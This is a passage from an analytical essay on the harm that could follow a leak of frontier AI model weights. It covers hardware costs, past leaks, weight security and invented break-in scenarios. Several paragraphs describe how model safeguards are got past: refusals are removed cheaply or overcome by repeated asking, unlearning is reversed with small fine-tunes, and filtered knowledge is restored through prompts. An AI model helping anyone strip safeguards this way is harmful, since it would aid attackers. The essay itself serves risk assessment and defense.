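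All these estimates depend heavily on the tests used. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the closed models, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. SemiAnalysis found no open model that equalled GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release. An average can also hide sudden jumps. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would match them.

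### Running a trillion parameters

Within ten days of the leak, people were running LLaMA on laptops. The largest models of 2026 are too large for that. Companies seldom publish the size of their closed models, but several open ones have a trillion parameters or more. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion. The table gives the memory needed for the weights alone, and the number of machines needed to hold them after quantization to 4.5 bits per weight.

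| Model | 16 bits (GB) | 4.5 bits (GB) | 80 GB data-centre cards | Mac Studios with 512 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 26 | 7.3 | 1 | 1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 130 | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| One trillion parameters | 2,000 | 563 | 8 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 5,600 | 1,575 | 20 | 4 |

Renting eight cards would cost $16 an hour at the 2023 price of $2 each, or about $11,500 for a month of continuous use. That is too much for most hobbyists but affordable for a successful ransomware gang, and trivial for a government. Copying the file is not much of an obstacle either, since 563 GB would take about four hours at the 40 megabytes a second that Presser's log implies.

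People who use large open models usually avoid this expense by paying a hosting company for each token. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with two of Anthropic's models. A respectable host would not offer a stolen model, so anyone using one would have to buy or rent machines themselves, or find a criminal who had. A leaked model could therefore be harder to use than a slightly weaker open model.

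This obstacle shrinks over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming card matched the best models from a year or less before. People with a leaked model could also train a smaller one on its answers, the method Stanford used to make Alpaca. This works best for narrow skills, which may be all a criminal needs.

### Which safeguards would survive

LLaMA had no safeguards, but a closed model in 2026 usually has several. The company can monitor conversations, ban users and run classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous material. None of these is in the weights, so a thief would get the model without them. Refusal training is in the weights, but people can remove it cheaply, as they did with Llama 2-Chat. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again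 a few times.

Developers have also tried "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites several studies in which further training on fewer than 100 examples brought the knowledge back.

Leaving the dangerous material out of the original training works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. Filtering did not hurt the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. But a user who had the right documents could get around the filter by putting them in the prompt.

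Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking, because a model can be a good programmer without knowing how to grow a virus, but finding a security flaw is much like finding any other bug. Moonshot tried to separate hacking from programming before it published the weights of K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the failure rate, but K3.1 Pro still did far better than Kimi K3, which had scored 33%.

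That 33% is close to the 32.2% that Kimi K3 scored in July in tests by the British and American governments. Top American models averaged 76.2% at the time, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). If the two tests were the same, K3.1 Pro had overtaken July's American average within about three months, even after Moonshot held it back. Maier notes that K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot's filter probably affected only that later stage, so somebody with enough examples of attacks might be able to restore much of what it left out.

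A company that plans to publish its weights has to rely on safeguards built into them, while one that plans to keep them private can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and guard it with outside filters, which is often better for its customers. If the private weights leaked without the filters, they could be more dangerous than those of an open model with the same general ability.

### Other leaks and the protection of weights

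At least two other companies have had model weights leak in a similar way. In October 2022, hackers broke into NovelAI, which sold a service for writing stories and drawing anime pictures. Its image models soon appeared in a torrent on 4chan. NovelAI had built them on Stable Diffusion, which had been publicly available since August, so people already had a fairly good substitute. Hobbyists merged the leaked weights into many later anime models, much as they built on LLaMA.

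In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed a few days later that it was one of the company's old models, built on Llama 2, and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The employee had only a quantized copy, but people converted it back to 16 bits and fine-tuned it. Mistral made little effort to have it removed, and Mensch joked that the uploader might consider giving credit. Less than three months later, Meta released a better model of the same size, Llama 3 70B.

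These cases support the view that leaks do little lasting harm, but the three companies' leaked models were all close to something already public. Image generators also show why a model's danger shouldn't be judged by its general ability, since people can use them to cause harm even though they can't help with chemistry or computer security. The *International AI Safety Report* update says that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

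In April 2026, people used Claude Mythos without permission. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because of its hacking ability, so the unauthorized access was serious. But because these people did not get the weights, Anthropic could still find out what they had done with the model and shut them out once it noticed, which Meta could not do after the LLaMA weights leaked in 2023.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues, is the most detailed study of how to protect weights. They listed 38 ways an attacker might obtain weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and defined five levels of security. The lowest stops amateurs, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable governments. They thought reaching the highest level would take years and need help from national security agencies.

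Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely watched systems and reducing the number of people with access. Meta did the opposite when it sent LLaMA to thousands of researchers. Mistral's leak also came from someone outside the company who had a copy, so good internal security would not have prevented either leak.

The size of a large model's weight file helps protect it from theft. If a company limits outgoing data from the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte a second, a 563 GB copy takes six and a half days to transfer, and the full 2,000 GB takes 23. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun using such limits. They give the company time to notice a theft over the network, but they don't stop an employee from leaving with a disk.

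### Who gets the weights

When a model leaks through a public torrent, as LLaMA did, everyone finds out at once. Criminals get the model, but so do researchers and security companies. The developer can warn the people most at risk, and within days outsiders know roughly what the model can do. Most people who download it mean no harm, as LLaMA's history shows.

A government that stole the weights would have good reasons to keep the theft secret. Far fewer people would use the model than if it had leaked by torrent, but they would be much more capable, with money for hardware and years of experience in espionage. The developer might not know about the theft, in which case nobody would hurry to fix the flaws the model could find. The government could also study the weights to improve its own country's models, and that advantage might last after open models had caught up.

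*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recommends that, before testing a model, developers describe the attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Somebody with little skill gains most from a model that explains each step, while a state laboratory already has experts and may gain more from one that works quickly on thousands of targets. A single estimate of the harm from a leak would mix these cases together.

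### Estimating the harm beforehand

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested what people might do with the weights. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, assuming a determined attacker would do the same. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, where it could search the web, and on security puzzles that it had to solve by writing and running code.

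Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both subjects. Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and that other leading open models scored about the same. Zhang adds that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to open models' abilities in biology but would not advance them substantially.

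A company could do the same with a model it intends to keep private. It would remove the refusals, train the model for the worst uses it can think of, and compare the result with the best free model after similar training. The difference is an estimate of what a thief would gain on the day of the theft. The test would be worth repeating every few months, because new open models reduce the difference, while better software can make a leaked model easier to use, as llama.cpp did with LLaMA.

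Getting a working attack from a model proves that the model can produce it, but failing to get one is weaker evidence of safety, because the tester may have missed a better method. The computer scientist David Krueger made this point to the Canadian parliament in February 2026. The same month, Zhang writes, Anthropic could not confidently rule out, even after extensive testing, that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a state with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. A company may therefore have to decide how strongly to protect some models' weights without knowing how dangerous those models are.

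### Do substitutes make a leak harmless?

There is a good case that a leak would matter little in 2026, because anyone who wants a capable model with no company watching can already download one. According to an article in Lawfare, Kimi 2.5 did about as well on structured security tasks as two leading American models released one or two months earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. A leaked model would be better than the free ones for a few months, but most attackers do not need the best. The NCSC found that they were using old weaknesses, which a mediocre model can exploit if the victim has not fixed them. Criminals who want a top closed model can often buy access from an illegal reseller without paying for eight data-centre cards to run one themselves.

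Defenders would have the leaked model too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, thought this was overstated. He said a hospital cannot change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

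The opposing case starts with Papadatos's point. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. A leak takes that time away. Four months is a very long time for an attacker who can turn a published fix into a working attack for $1,000, even though it is short for a hospital that has to replace old equipment. The later release of an equally good free model does not undo harm done in the meantime, such as the theft of medical records.

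The argument from substitutes also depends on somebody publishing a substitute. That was likely with LLaMA, because several laboratories were already training similar models and had no strong reason to withhold them. It is less likely for a model whose main danger is a skill that developers have begun to hold back. Moonshot's cut was small, but a later one might be larger. According to Mozilla, the US government also debated a ban on open weights in 2026 before deciding against it. If developers or governments stopped the release of models above some level of hacking ability, a leaked model above that level would have no free equivalent, and its lead could last for years. Nobody could recall the leaked model, so a single leak could defeat the restriction even if every other company obeyed it.

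The argument from substitutes is therefore strongest for a model that has been on sale for some months and is only slightly better than the free ones, and weakest for an unreleased model with a dangerous ability that no open model has.

### Two scenarios

The numbers below are invented, except the gaps of four and seven months, which come from the estimates above. In both scenarios the weights leak by torrent, and 100 criminal groups have the hardware and skill to use them. With the best free model, each group would break into ten organisations a month.

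| Assumption | Ordinary model | Unreleased hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the leak | two months after release | six months before planned release |
| Gap between release and a free equivalent | 4 months | 7 months |
| Lead time | 2 months | 13 months |
| Break-ins per group per month with the leaked model | 11 | 30 at first |
| How the extra break-ins end | a free equivalent arrives | owners repair the flaws over six months |
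| Extra break-ins after the leak | 200 | 6,000 |

The ordinary model lets each of the 100 groups carry out one extra break-in a month for two months, or 200 in total. The groups would have carried out 2,000 in that time anyway, so the leak adds 10%. Then a free model of the same quality is released, and the leaked copies still online make no further difference.

The unreleased model finds flaws that nobody knew about. Each group makes 20 extra break-ins a month at first, and the number falls steadily to zero over six months as companies repair their systems. The average is ten a month per group, so the total is 100 × 10 × 6 = 6,000. That is 30 times as many as in the first scenario, although the lead time is only six and a half times as long.

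But the leak did not necessarily cause all 6,000 break-ins. Without it, a free model with the same ability would have arrived 13 months later, and criminals could have used that model to exploit any flaws that remained. If companies had repaired 80% of the flaws by then, 1,200 break-ins would still have happened, and the leak would be responsible for the other 4,800. If they had repaired only 20%, 4,800 would still have happened. The leak would then have added 1,200 and made the rest happen about a year earlier.

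In the second scenario, the harm from the leak depends mostly on how well defenders would have used the time they lost. If a company lets defenders use a dangerous model before anyone else can get it, they can make better use of that time, so a leak of the weights does more harm.

Suppose instead that one government stole the same model, kept it secret, and used it to make 20 extra break-ins a month, as many as a criminal group made at first. Nobody would know to look for the flaws, so the monthly number might not fall. If it didn't, the total over 13 months would be 260. That is far fewer than 6,000, but the government could aim them at ministries, power companies and rival AI laboratories.
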